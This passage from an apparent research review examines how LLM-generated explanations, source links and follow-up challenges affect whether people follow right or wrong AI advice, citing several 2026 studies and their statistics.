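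In the car experiment, the explanations significantly increased how often people followed right advice (p = 0.007), while the increase for wrong advice was not significant (p = 0.515). But the two effects did not differ significantly, so the explanations may simply have made people follow all advice more. Accuracy still rose by about 2.9 percentage points because the advice was usually right. Even the most accurate group decided correctly only 66.9% of the time, less often than if they had always followed the AI.

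Mishra and colleagues also tested the effect of showing people the separate judgments behind the AI's advice. GPT-5.1 judged each car from the photographs alone, from the written specifications alone, and from both together. Some people saw all three judgments and others saw only the combined one. Seeing all three raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.8% to 74.7%, but it also raised the share of wrong advice they followed from 58.1% to 64.2%.

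People followed the combined advice more when they saw that the photographs and specifications led to the same verdict, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement didn't indicate accuracy. Seeing that the verdicts conflicted didn't change people's decisions.

The used-car experiment also shows that making people wait isn't enough to stop them from following wrong advice. Everyone had to look at each car for at least 20 seconds before moving on, and people still followed about 61% of wrong advice. No group could answer sooner, so the experiment can't show whether the wait helped.

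More persuasive explanations did not have a stronger effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people received GPT-4o's predictions about incomes or students' exam results. Some saw the prediction alone, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between these groups (p = 0.44). People followed the AI significantly more when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw the prediction alone (p = 0.03), but not when they saw extremely persuasive ones, which may have seemed exaggerated.

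Much of the added reliance was on wrong AI advice. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because Marusich and colleagues looked for the pattern only after finding that people followed the AI more without becoming more accurate. They compared the explanations with text from newer models and don't expect those models to change the results much, but they haven't tested this on people.

Links to sources helped people more than explanations did. In the general-knowledge experiment, adding links to answers that had no explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that people need a way to verify an answer. Links also take little effort to use, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they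 had clicked and 24.2% if they hadn't. People chose whether to click, so some of that difference may reflect how careful they were.

### Why a paragraph is harder to critique than a list of words

A highlighted word means only that the word pushed the prediction in a certain direction, while a sentence usually contains several claims. For example, one of GPT-4's comments in the income task was that a person's ten years of education might be "slightly below the threshold for high-earning positions", so a high income was less likely. If someone presses "disagree", the system can't determine whether they doubt that the threshold exists, that it applies to this person, or that education matters much here.

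The answer is also hard to reuse. The film-review system can apply someone's judgment of one word to similar words, but a comment about one person's education contains both a general belief and a judgment about that person. A system would have to separate the two before applying the belief to anyone else.

Readers can notice some errors only by comparing sentences. In the general-knowledge experiment, one explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, or about half. Each sentence sounds plausible, so someone who judged them one at a time could easily accept them all.

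Contradictions in an AI's explanation help people who notice them reject wrong answers. People still followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it did not (p = 0.002). But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not added them deliberately, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.

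Good writing can also hide a lack of substance. Kim and colleagues point out that people who lack time or knowledge judge explanations by superficial qualities such as fluency, and language models are very fluent. Readers can more easily see that something is odd when an explanation is just a list of words like "this", "was" and "annoying".

Written explanations do have the advantage that they can describe how things are related. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that highlights on single words can't show that a name in a claim matches the same name in the evidence. A sentence can, and it can also express objections like those annotators made to the income model, such as that working hours matter less in farming. So language may be a good way to express critiques, even if written explanations are difficult to critique.

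Written reasoning may also be persuasive without showing what the model used, as Sun warns. The experiments themselves show how easily this happens. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain advice from a different model, whose workings it could not see. Kim and colleagues obtained explanations for both the right and wrong answers to each question by asking why each was correct. Marusich and colleagues told GPT-4o to give its prediction before its explanation, so the explanation's words can't have influenced the prediction.

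A user who finds a flaw in such a paragraph has therefore found a bad argument for the answer, but the answer may still be correct.

### Challenging a written answer

Chatbot users can object to an answer in their own words and see how the chatbot responds. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people each answered three questions with ChatGPT's help. They then tried the same questions again using follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources, asking why the answer might be wrong or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong.

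People changed their answer in only three of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right. In two of those cases, ChatGPT was wrong in the first round and right in the second. In the third, it was wrong in both rounds, but the person worked out the right answer after several exchanges. Confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Some people felt more confident because ChatGPT had repeated its answer, but wrong answers can be stable too, as in the bird experiment.

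The study had no comparison group, so even the three improvements might have come from answering the question a second time. Its participants also challenged whole answers more than individual steps. *Interactive Reasoning* did let people edit individual steps, but it didn't measure the accuracy of their decisions.

A controlled test would give everyone the same written reasoning, some of it containing an error. One group would correct the steps and then see a new answer, a second would read the reasoning and then see a new answer generated without their input, and a third would only read the reasoning. Comparing the first two groups would show whether correcting steps helps more than just seeing a second answer. The researchers would also need to check how often correcting a step changes the model's answer, because the model may not have used that step.
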